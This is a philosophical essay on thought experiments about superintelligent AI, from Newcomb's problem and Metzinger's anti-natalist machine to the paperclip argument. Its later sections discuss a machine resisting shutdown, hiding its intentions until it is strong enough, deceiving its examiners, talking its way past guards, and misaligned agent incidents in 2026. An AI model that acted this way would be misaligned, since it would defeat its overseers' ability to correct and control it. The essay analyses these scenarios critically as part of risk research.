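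The philosopher Simon Beck replied to Wilkes that a thought experiment tests whether our own concept, such as that of a person, can make sense of what happens in an imaginary world, not how its inhabitants would use the word. We therefore don't need details about their society, such as how they run their universities. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* rejects this reply because Wilkes already assumed that we would use our own concept, and wanted a full background only so that readers could tell which change had affected their judgement.

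Beck also suggested using far-fetched cases only to refute theories, never to support them. Huemer's story about the disintegration ray fits this restriction, since it counts against egoism without supporting any rival theory. But the restriction doesn't remove Wilkes's difficulty, because a verdict that comes from a detail the reader supplied can neither support nor refute a theory.

A better reply is that readers can check which details matter by telling the story with several different backgrounds and seeing whether their answer changes. If it changes, they have found a fact that matters and can ask the author to supply it; otherwise, the gaps are harmless. Asking for a missing fact isn't fighting the hypothetical, and an author who refuses to answer is responsible if readers give up.

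Wilkes also required a thought experiment to be consistent with current scientific theories, whereas philosophers usually require only that it contain no contradiction. She distrusted what people can conceive as a guide to what is possible. People can easily picture an iron bar floating on water, although iron is more than seven times as dense, but they can't picture what it is like to feel gradients in water pressure, which some fish do feel.

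A superintelligence meets this demand more easily than a splitting person does, because no accepted theory makes human intelligence the upper limit. *Experiment THIS!* quotes Derek Parfit's discussion of personal identity, which calls cases that break the laws of nature "deeply impossible" and the rest "merely technically impossible". An intellect far better than ours is at most technically impossible. A perfect predictor is more doubtful, since there may be formal limits on prediction.

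### Judging what nobody can picture

Readers may be unable to judge a case even when its description is complete. Lieberman (2014) took this view in his lecture *Fight the Hypo*, after decades of teaching law. In it, he retracted the advice of a textbook he had co-written, which told students not to quarrel with a hypothetical and just answer the question.

Lieberman called the cases he distrusted FAKE, which stands for "Facts Are Known Exactly". His main example was the trolley problem. His audience voted about four to one to divert the trolley, but about 45 to one against pushing a fat man off a footbridge to stop it. Yet in both cases, acting kills one innocent person and saves five.

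Lieberman didn't think this revealed an inconsistency. Anyone really standing on that bridge would wonder whether the man was heavy enough to stop a trolley, whether he would fight back and whether they might both fall. Readers are supposed to ignore these doubts, but they may be unable to. If so, their answers would be about a more realistic case than the one in the story.

His legal examples are more useful for thinking about Omega. An elderly woman with poor eyesight testifies, truthfully, that she saw your client near the scene of a crime. He is innocent, but her testimony will probably convict him. The lawyers' code of conduct allows you to make her look unreliable. Lieberman objected that if you knew for certain that she was telling the truth, it would be wrong to discredit her. If everyone knew that, there would be no point in calling her as a witness, because the judge could tell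 the jury what she saw. Lawyers cross-examine witnesses because nobody has this kind of knowledge.

Many moral rules may work in the same way. People who break promises in secret often get caught, and people who kill for the greater good are often wrong about what will happen. A rule against doing either is useful because people are bad at spotting the exceptions. When Omega guarantees that your case is an exception, the act may still feel wrong, but you can't tell from the feeling alone whether the rule has some deeper basis or you have just followed it all your life and can't switch the feeling off.

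Lieberman took his argument too far when he applied it to logic. In a puzzle by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Readers must decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Lieberman defended the second answer, arguing that Linda might only agree to be a teller if she could also be an activist.

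But suppose 5 in 100 women like Linda become tellers, and all five are activists. Then the chance that Linda is a teller and the chance that she is an activist teller are both 5%. The second can never be higher, because every activist teller is a teller. People who choose the second option may be reading the first as "a teller who is not an activist". If so, Lieberman was right that they are answering a different question, but that is a reason to reword the question rather than refuse it.

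Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment built to draw out a particular intuition. According to the blog post *Real People* (Man Without Qualities, 2007), he thought such pumps had distorted theories of consciousness but was good at building them himself.

One of the intuition pumps Dennett criticised is Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a room without colours and knows every physical fact about colour vision. She then sees a red tomato. Most people think she learns something new, namely what red looks like, and Jackson inferred that not all facts are physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes how Dennett rewrote the ending. In his version, someone shows Mary a bright blue banana, and she complains at once about the trick. She can tell the colour is wrong because she already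 knows everything physical about seeing colours, including how seeing blue would affect her.

Dennett thought that people who hear the original story don't follow its instructions. They can't imagine someone who knows every physical fact about colour, so they imagine someone who knows a great deal, and such a person might well be surprised on first seeing a red tomato. The word "superintelligent" can lead to the same mistake. Most people who try to imagine an intellect far beyond ours will picture a very clever human, perhaps one who is colder and talks faster, and their judgements will be about that human.

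Elster (2011), in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, separated two arguments against cases involving ray guns and creatures that don't exist. The first is that moral principles are for guiding action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. Elster thought this argument had an important flaw. The second is that people can't apply their moral sense to such cases. He found this plausible because we often fail to imagine an outlandish case properly and so can't judge it, not because he thought our moral sense works only in this world.

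Elster's explanation also implies that an outlandish case is legitimate when readers can imagine it well enough to judge it. Huemer's disintegration ray passes this test because everyone understands what it would be to kill a man who is in the way, and the ray only makes it quick and easy. Newcomb's problem passes too, because readers have to imagine two boxes and a long run of correct predictions, not what it is like to be Omega. A case fails if readers would need to understand what the superintelligence understands in order to judge it.

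The philosopher of science John Norton offers a way to depend less on imagination. He holds that a thought experiment is an argument, and that it can teach us only what follows from its premises. If so, you can write the premises down and check them. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a good example from the Roman poet Lucretius, who wanted to prove that space is infinite. He imagined someone throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies through, that wasn't the edge. If it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. He concluded that space has no edge and must go on forever.

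This is easy to picture, and it convinced people for centuries. But its last step wrongly assumes that anything without an edge is infinite. The circumference of a circle has no edge, but it isn't infinite. Picturing the spear more vividly would never have revealed the mistake.

The woman who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can write down her argument too. Besides the facts about the boxes, it needs the premise that you should make a choice if it leaves you better off however the things you can't affect turn out. It doesn't depend on an intuition about a superior mind. One-boxers mostly reject the premise, and they can do so without any opinion on whether Omega, the predictor, exists.

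Norton holds that a thought experiment is an argument. The philosopher Michael Bishop objected that two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same thought experiment, as Jackson and Dennett seem to do with Mary. If Norton is right, their two arguments are two thought experiments, and they are talking past each other. If one thought experiment can go with several arguments, it is hard to see how it could be identical to any of them. Norton has replied, but readers who only want to know whether to accept a premise don't need to settle the dispute. They can write out both arguments and check each one.

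A more important limit of Norton's method is that some premises rest only on intuition. Huemer's argument needs the premise that vaporising the man would be wrong, and writing this down gives you no new reason to believe it. But it does show you exactly which intuition the argument uses, so you can ask whether it is one that people are likely to get right.

*A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (2011) holds that the legitimacy of an imaginary case depends much more on the argument around it than on how possible it is. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022), also a defence, reaches a similar view using a distinction from social science. An experiment has internal validity if its result really comes from what the experimenter changed, and external validity if the result carries over to other settings. Wilkes's objection concerns internal validity,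 and Lieberman's mostly concerns external validity. Imaginary cases can lack either kind, but so can real experiments, and nobody thinks this is a reason to give up experiments.

### A superintelligence that knows best

Omega usually supplies facts. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a superintelligence that supplies moral conclusions as well. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, asks us to assume a machine that surpasses people in every field, including moral reasoning, and that we all recognise this. The machine is also benevolent. It respects our interests and the values we originally gave it, so nobody has to worry that its goals might conflict with ours. The machine studies life on Earth and reasons roughly as follows:

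1. Conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise, and almost none of them has a life in which the good outweighs the bad.
2. Preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. People already half accept this, since they think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier.
3. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
4. It would therefore be best for future conscious beings on this planet never to exist.

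Metzinger argues that people can't accept this because evolution has given them an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to stay alive. The machine has no such bias and decides to act on its conclusion, though Metzinger doesn't describe what it does. Anti-natalists, who think it is bad to come into existence, generally want people to stop having children but don't want anyone killed.

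An obvious complaint is that Metzinger has built in the conclusion. If readers accept that the machine is the best judge of ethics there is, and that it judges that we shouldn't exist, they have nothing left to decide. Another author could just as easily invent a superintelligence that finds life wonderful and tells everyone to have ten children. Both machines would have the same credentials, so the credentials can't help us choose between them. Metzinger's machine makes the moral judgement for you, whereas when Omega tells you that nobody will discover your broken promise, you still have to decide whether breaking it is wrong.

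The charge of existence bias has a similar weakness. Metzinger can use it to answer anyone who disagrees, but a bias only explains why people might believe something without good evidence. It doesn't show that the belief is false, just as parents' bias about their children's talents doesn't show that the children are untalented.

Metzinger himself claims much less than his machine does. He says the scenario is not a prediction and he assigns it no probability. He calls it a "cognitive tool" to keep the public debate about AI from turning shallow. Most of that debate is about machines whose goals turn out to conflict with human survival. Metzinger wanted people to consider a machine that took our values more seriously than we do, and to look harder at the minds those values come from. The scenario is meant to show only that a superior moral agent could conceivably become an anti-natalist out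 of compassion. To show that something is conceivable, an author may stipulate anything that doesn't contradict itself.

He also admits that the machine's claim about how much creatures suffer may be false, or that people might make it false for themselves through meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain, perhaps with the machine's help. He adds that this would not help wild animals.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor agrees with Metzinger that there may well be an existence bias, and that reducing suffering may matter more than creating happiness. But he suspects that the set-up is "underdetermined and thus begging the question", because there is no single correct way to teach a machine ethics. A machine that learns what people value from what they choose will see that nearly everyone chooses to go on living, and will never conclude that they are biased.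 A machine that instead works out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent could reach different answers, because people can resolve their inconsistencies in many ways.

The programmers who choose a method would therefore settle much of the outcome before the machine examined any lives. Metzinger can't reply that the machine has discovered the moral truth, because he doesn't believe there is one. On his account, it only looks for the best way to make our moral intuitions consistent. Gloor objects that "best" has no definite meaning until someone defines it.

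Gloor then turns the story into a question for readers. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence offers to work out your values and will follow your instructions exactly. Would you let it conclude that your wish to go on existing is a mistake, or would you forbid that conclusion in advance? You can answer without agreeing that the machine is right about anything, and your answer shows how far you would trust an argument that went against everything you want. The case seems much more useful for this than as an argument about whether to have children.

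In *Wrong-way reductions*, part of his online book *Meaningness*, David Chapman describes people who replace a difficult problem with one that looks tidier but is harder. It would be a mistake, for example, to work out which team will win a match by first predicting each team's exact score. He says that people who base ethics on God's commands do the same thing, because they replace the hard problem of how to act with the impossible task of knowing what God wants. Appeals to what a superintelligence would conclude as a perfect moral judge have the same fault. We don't know what it would conclude, so an author has to work out its conclusions with his own mind and then attribute them to a better one.

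The machine adds only the assurance that the claims about suffering, urgency and nonexistence are true. Without it, the argument still contains those claims, and a human philosopher could defend each of them.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between abstraction and idealisation explains what went wrong. Abstraction leaves out some of the facts about an agent, while idealisation adds things that aren't true of it. Conclusions about a shopper should apply to real shoppers if you only leave out what she is buying, but they may apply to nobody if you assume that she knows every price in the city. Metzinger abstracts when he doesn't say what hardware his machine runs on, but he idealises when he gives it unrivalled moral judgement and perfect respect for our values. What he says about such a machine therefore doesn't show how far anyone should trust the moral advice of a real one.

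Idealisation is sometimes acceptable. Newcomb's problem often includes a predictor that is never wrong, but many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner's column didn't rely on its infallibility. Metzinger's thought experiment idealises the machine's moral authority, and without that assumption we still have to argue about suffering.

### Predicting a better player

Some critics think it pointless to reason about superintelligent minds at all. They argue that such a mind would by definition think of things we can't, so we can't know what it would do. Saying that something happened because the machine was superintelligent would then explain no more than saying it happened by magic, since either explanation would fit any outcome and give no reason to expect a particular one.

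Yudkowsky answered this in 2008, in Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves. Suppose Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster, whom Yudkowsky calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, which means he expects Kasparov to win. A draw or a win for Mr. G would count against that belief.

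In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different. To make this prediction, he has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

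In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, someone objected that being able to predict the end without the steps can't be a sign of intelligence, because we can do the same with coin tosses, and coins aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will fall between 49% and 51% about 95 times in 100.

The objection is correct, but coins and drivers respond differently to interference. If you close a road, the driver finds another way and still reaches the airport, whereas if you bend the coin, the share of heads changes and nothing corrects it. A thermostat is more like the driver. You can predict that a room will stay at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on, and opening a window only makes it come on more. Thermostats aren't clever either, so these predictions depend on a goal and the ability to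 reach it. Intelligence matters because it lets an agent get round more obstacles.

The chess example is enough to show that "superintelligent" doesn't mean "magic". If a superintelligence has the goal of making paperclips and is able to make them, we can predict that it will make a great many, and the prediction would be wrong if it made none. But chess makes prediction unusually easy, and some of the reasons for this don't apply outside the game.

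Everyone knows the goal in chess, and Yudkowsky knows that his friend is trying to reach the airport. If a stranger picked you up without saying where he was going, knowing that he was the best driver in the country wouldn't help you predict where you would end up. Thought experiments stipulate the goal, so the chess argument works well for an imaginary paperclip maximiser. It helps much less with a machine whose goals nobody knows.

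The goal also has to be clear enough for you to recognise success, as it is with checkmate or a warehouse full of paperclips. Metzinger's machine is supposed to be better than anyone at finding "whatever is in humanity's best interest", but that goal isn't clear enough. People who disagree about ethics will disagree about whether the machine has succeeded, even if they can watch everything it does.

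The chess argument also supports much less than people often use it to show. You can predict that Kasparov will win without being able to predict that he will sacrifice his queen. Similarly, even if you can predict that the maximiser will get its paperclips, you need a further argument to conclude that it will kill everyone on the way, perhaps that people would try to switch it off, or that it would want the land they live on. Such arguments can be good, because some steps are part of every workable plan. You can't predict your friend's route, but you can predict that he won't let the car run out of fuel. The chess argument doesn't settle whether getting rid of people is necessary to every plan, like fuel, or something the maximiser could easily do without, like a particular left turn.

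Finally, skill only helps where a winning move exists. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and even a brilliant chess player can't win with only a king left. We can work this out from the rules of these games, but elsewhere we often don't know whether a winning move exists. Suppose an author says that a superintelligence could talk any guard into letting it out of a locked room, and a reader asks how. The author may fairly answer that he can't name the words, just as Yudkowsky can't name Kasparov's moves. But he still needs some reason to think that every guard can be persuaded, and if his only reason is that the machine is superintelligent, he is using "superintelligent" to mean "magic".

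## The case for starting from weaker AI

An author who can't say how a superintelligence would get past its guards can assume a less capable system instead. Some writers on AI risk think an argument should start from the least capable system its conclusion requires. If a machine no cleverer than a good engineer could cause the disaster, the author shouldn't ask readers to suppose anything cleverer. Readers who find superintelligence implausible would then still have to answer the argument.

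A warning about AI is bolder if it assumes a weaker system. A warning that a bridge will collapse under a 1,000-tonne lorry needn't worry anyone, because the same is true of most bridges. It is harder to establish that the bridge will collapse under a 10-tonne lorry, but if it is true, the owner should close the bridge today. Similarly, "if someone builds a superintelligence with the wrong goal, it will destroy us" is easier to defend than the same claim about a system only slightly better than existing ones, but it is also less useful.

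### Four steps to the paperclip disaster

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser destroys humanity within a few sentences, but the argument behind the story has four steps:

1. A machine of any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, including making paperclips.
2. Almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and to stop people switching it off.
3. The machine can overcome the people who oppose it.
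4. People get no chance to correct their mistake.

The list begins with the orthogonality thesis, which hardly anyone disputes for weak machines. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) illustrates it with chess computers, which differ greatly in skill but all have the same goal. The thesis is harder to accept for superintelligence, because readers may suspect that a mind far better than ours would see that making paperclips doesn't justify destroying a planet.

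The thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim and then talk as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom pointed out that a member of a social species may be loyal to its group and resent free-riders, while an artificial mind needn't do either. That is a good reply to someone who thinks a clever machine is bound to behave well, but it doesn't show how likely a hostile one is, just as knowing that a keyboard can produce any sentence doesn't tell you which sentences people type. To judge what is likely, an author has to look at how engineers give machines their goals. Language models, for instance, learn from vast amounts of human writing, which at least makes human ideas of good and bad available to them.

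The next step is instrumental convergence, in which different goals give machines the same reason to act. A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off, and the same is true of a robot that makes paperclips or cures diseases. Even without a built-in wish to survive, a machine has this reason if it can foresee that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal. That takes some ability to plan and some knowledge of its own situation, but much less than superintelligence.

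A machine that has a use for resources won't necessarily try to seize them. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 paperclips by obeying its owners, or it can try to take over the factory, which would yield a million paperclips if it succeeded and none if it failed. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should try whenever its chance of success is better than 1 in 1,000. A weak machine might therefore rebel and lose, which would warn people. But if its chance is 1% today and would be 50% next year, rebelling now yields 10,000 paperclips on average and waiting yields 500,000, so it does better to obey for a year. A machine that wants only 1,000 paperclips has little to gain from rebelling.

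Those odds depend on whether the machine can overcome human opposition, which is where the story uses superintelligence. But overcoming opposition takes power, and intelligence is only one source of power. HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, doesn't need to be a genius to kill sleeping astronauts, because it runs the ship's life support. A system could also gain an advantage by running as a million copies, or by working faster than people can react. People would have whatever defences exist at the time, including other AI systems.

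The paperclip story ends as it does only if people can't recover from the machine's first serious failure and correct it, an assumption that often goes unstated. People build dangerous machines all the time, and they usually survive the first failures and fix the design. A superintelligence could prevent this by hiding its intentions until nobody could stop it. But mistakes can also become hard to undo for more ordinary reasons, such as everyone depending on the machine.

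An author can therefore defend the first two steps without mentioning superintelligence. Superintelligence would be enough to support the other two, but something else might also be enough.

### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon think the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, so the argument fails. They reduce the argument to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis.

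Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, so the machine is like us but better at nearly everything. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. An argument that switches between these senses is invalid, just as you can't infer from "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" that rivers have something that lends money.

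Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout, such as the instrumental one. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, already finds winning moves better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, an improved version would have to step outside its original problem and consider, for example, bribing its opponent or what would happen if somebody turned it off. Müller and Cannon regard stepping outside the problem in this way as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep deciding which goals matter as the battle changes and may give up one battle to win the war.

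People can reflect on their goals and change them. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win. A machine with general intelligence that surpasses us in every field should be able to do this too. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Allowing the machine the first kind of thought but not the second seems arbitrary to them.

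In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Cannon (2021) invited LessWrong's readers to find anything that he and Müller had missed. The fullest reply came from the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He argued that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could consider whether it has the right goal, but the only standard it could judge by is how many paperclips would result. In most situations, it would conclude that it would make more paperclips by keeping its goal than by switching to another, such as preserving ecosystems.

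There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser reflects on its goal and, using only instrumental reasoning, gives it up because doing so yields more paperclips.

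Häggström also answered the claim that the machine can't have certain thoughts. It can consider the idea that killing everyone is bad, just as it can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. Greater intelligence makes it less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. To a machine that cares only about Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". If killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, it isn't bad in this sense, and an intelligent machine won't believe that it is. If "bad" means something else, such as causing suffering, the machine may agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway.

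Häggström admitted that his reply would fail if there are moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and whoever knows them is bound to act on them. The maximiser would then give up paperclips. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he was sceptical of the combination. Even if all three are true, people might not be safe. If the moral truth were that pleasure should be maximised, the machine might replace us with matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Häggström also conceded that his defence was a little circular, since it assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he was defending.

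This assumption explains much of the disagreement. Häggström's maximiser has exactly one goal, so it has nothing else to judge that goal by. The adult at the chessboard cares about both winning and the child, and gives up the win for the child's sake. A machine trained on many kinds of task may turn out more like the adult, with several aims that can conflict. Reflection could then change what the machine does, although it might settle on aims that suit us no better. We can't tell whether a machine has a single fixed goal from the word "superintelligent", because that depends on how people build it.

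The ambiguity is easier to repair. An author can replace the word "intelligence" with a list of the abilities that each step needs, such as foreseeing what would happen if someone cut the power, or finding flaws in the software that protects a bank. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to outdo people at almost everything, presumably including ethics, but the paperclip story would be the same if the machine were mediocre at ethics. Müller and Cannon end up close to this position. They worry about a highly capable instrumental AI that people design or use badly, which they think could do very great damage without being a superintelligence.

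### What to suppose instead

Several writers have worked out in detail what a weaker supposition might be. Not all of them make the machine less intelligent.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means asking what people should do if transformative AI, which could greatly speed up science and technology, arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. In his main scenario, an imaginary company called Magma has good reason to think it can build such a system within a year. Magma trains its AI by approving or disapproving of what the AI does on a wide range of tasks. It can delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety without worrying that a competitor will release something similar but less safe.

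The AI in Karnofsky's scenario is still very powerful, but the world around it is familiar. This partly answers Wilkes's complaint that stories about strange beings leave their background blank, since readers already know what the courts, the internet and rival companies are like. But the scenario is somewhat unlikely even if the AI isn't, because a world on the brink of such a change would probably have changed a good deal already. Karnofsky himself expected the real transition to be slower than the one he described. He hoped that people would repeat the exercise as the world changed and learn from how their answers differed. One reader objected that the name "nearcasting" borrows credibility from "nowcasting", which has a record of success in weather forecasting and elections, while nearcasting has no record.

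The engineer Eric Drexler questioned a different premise in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He accepted that AI might eventually outdo people at every task, including AI research, but he doubted that anyone would need to build a single agent that did all of it in pursuit of its own goals. In his model, people use many separate services to translate documents, design circuits and help develop new services. Each does a limited job with limited resources and then stops. A translation service has no reason to acquire a factory, so the paperclip argument fails at the instrumental convergence step, even if the services together are far more capable than we are.

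The problem with Drexler's model is that customers may prefer agents. A firm that can give a month-long project to one system may not want to connect thirty services itself, and AI companies have worked hard to build agents. The combined services could also behave like an agent, even if nobody designed them to.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without an AI rebellion. They suppose that AI improves in small steps until it can replace people in most of what they do. In their view, governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to keep going. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials can't ignore them for long. If machines brought in the revenue, did the paperwork and guarded the borders, citizens would lose much of this influence. Oil revenue already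 makes it easier for some states to neglect their people.

No machine has to defeat anyone in this scenario, because each decision to replace a worker or an official may look sensible by itself. The mistake is hard to correct because a country that went back to human labour would fall behind its rivals. The paperclip story uses superintelligence to explain both the takeover and the difficulty of reversing it. This scenario explains them without superintelligence, but it needs the claim that people who own the machines and elect the governments would still lose control of both. That claim is about politics and economics, so someone can doubt it whatever they think about AI.

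Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, assume the least. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a tool, like electricity, that people can and should keep under control. They expect it to transform society over decades because, even if researchers invent things quickly, hospitals, banks and power companies are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think that people can limit a system's power however intelligent it becomes. In their view, the paperclip story depends on somebody putting a machine in charge of something important before trying it on something unimportant. A machine that took its orders absurdly literally would fail those earlier trials, so nobody would put it in charge of a factory.

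Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to cause harm, including through accidents and misuse, and want governments to make society better at withstanding many kinds of failure. Their reply to the paperclip story works well against a machine that misunderstands what people want, but less well against one that can deceive its examiners by showing them what they hope to see. They regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on both before and after they release a system.

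### The burning building

Writers on AI risk have argued for years over whether Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is about a machine that misunderstands people. In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time repeatedly until the outcome you specify occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You could keep adding conditions, but you would also have to cover burns, her state of mind and the family dog. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality.

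In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that usually did what its users meant. Some people said the thought experiments about superintelligent AI had been wrong, since giving a machine common sense had turned out to be fairly easy. Others replied that the argument had never depended on machines misunderstanding people, because a machine might represent exactly what someone wants without having the goal of providing it.

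Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, agreed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. But he thought they had also expected specifying those values to be difficult, a problem separate from getting AI to understand or care about them. Specifying them means producing something people can consult to find out how good or bad any outcome would be. A machine that understands your values may not provide this, because it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4, if asked, will answer that blowing up the building is a bad way to rescue your mother, and Barnett thought its moral judgement was close to that of an ordinary person. He concluded that specifying human values had turned out easier than MIRI suggested, and that its researchers should therefore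 be somewhat more hopeful, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

His evidence included a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first problem he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cares about.

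In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the example is about how much information it would take to describe human values, not about AI. This matters for AI because all of that information has to get into the machine's goals, and he thinks those are far harder to shape than its ability to predict. He has compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. A working machine might well contain ball bearings, but a lack of smoother ones isn't what prevents anyone from building it.

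In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one participant suggested that GPT-4 had made the wish much shorter, because a programmer can write "ask GPT-4 what is good" instead of writing out human morality. A critic answered that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. But a stranger on the telephone doesn't know the situation and thinks too slowly to be consulted on every decision. Another participant pointed out that a language model that is part of the machine and shares its knowledge has neither problem.

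The story can't settle the argument, because the Outcome Pump couldn't understand people or care about them. It does support the claim that if something very powerful pursues a crude description of what you want, you will probably hate the result. GPT-4 doesn't work that way, so it isn't evidence against this claim, but it is evidence against a forecast many readers took from such stories, that engineers would write down a machine's goal and the machine would follow it literally. Barnett later restated his case in roughly these terms, as a claim about what people on LessWrong commonly expected around 2015.

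Yudkowsky can fairly object that he never made this forecast in the story, but he can't control what other people learned from it. One admirer still reads it as a parable about AI and genies, and declined to drop that reading when Yudkowsky disowned it. It would have helped if Yudkowsky had said in 2007 which features of the Outcome Pump a real machine was supposed to share, and what evidence would count against the lesson. That would have been hard to do. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect machines to handle language so well so early.

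### What the events of 2026 tested

Three years later, there was more evidence to debate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that July that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI called its models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three outside researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

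In July, Anthropic also disclosed incidents from its cybersecurity tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

These events are a good reason to study weaker systems. OpenAI described the main model in the July incident as comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, which falls well short of Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence. Evidently, a system that doesn't meet that definition can still act in ways its makers didn't want.

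The events are mainly relevant to the steps about goals and instrumental convergence, though it is easy to infer too much from them. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and it didn't need an incident to support it. An incident can show that a particular way of training machines sometimes has results the trainers didn't want. But the same behaviour can have several causes, so an incident alone can't establish that the machine had an alien final goal, or that it was seeking resources or its own survival as a means to one.

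Finding the cause of a model's behaviour requires much more access than outsiders usually get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that independent researchers would need to run the models again in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for related cases. It would also help to remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. The models in the July incident also had reduced safeguards, so conclusions about them may not apply to the public versions.

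We can learn very little from the incidents about whether a machine could overcome human opposition, or whether people might get no chance to correct it. The companies found out what had happened, and OpenAI let outsiders study it. OpenAI also later held back a model, which Narayanan and Kapoor could cite as an example of a system failing its trials before public release. These responses are some evidence that people can correct systems of this kind, at least when they notice a problem and are willing to act on it.

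### The case that weaker systems leave out

Yudkowsky and Soares think this last gap is the whole difficulty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can make mistakes, study them and try again only while an AI is unable to kill everyone. Once it is able to, the methods they developed on less dangerous systems have to work the first time, because nobody would survive to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach after launch. If they are right, an argument that assumes a weaker system leaves out what makes the problem hard, because people can survive that system's failures.

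In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave two reasons to doubt that a system that behaves well when weak can be relied on to behave well when strong. A weak machine might behave well only because it would lose if it rebelled, and so wait until it is stronger. Or it might sincerely want to make its sponsor happy, which at first it can do only by pleasing him in the usual ways. Later it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain, which achieves the same goal more fully. In either case, people would see a long record of machines becoming safer as they became smarter, and would wrongly expect the trend to continue.

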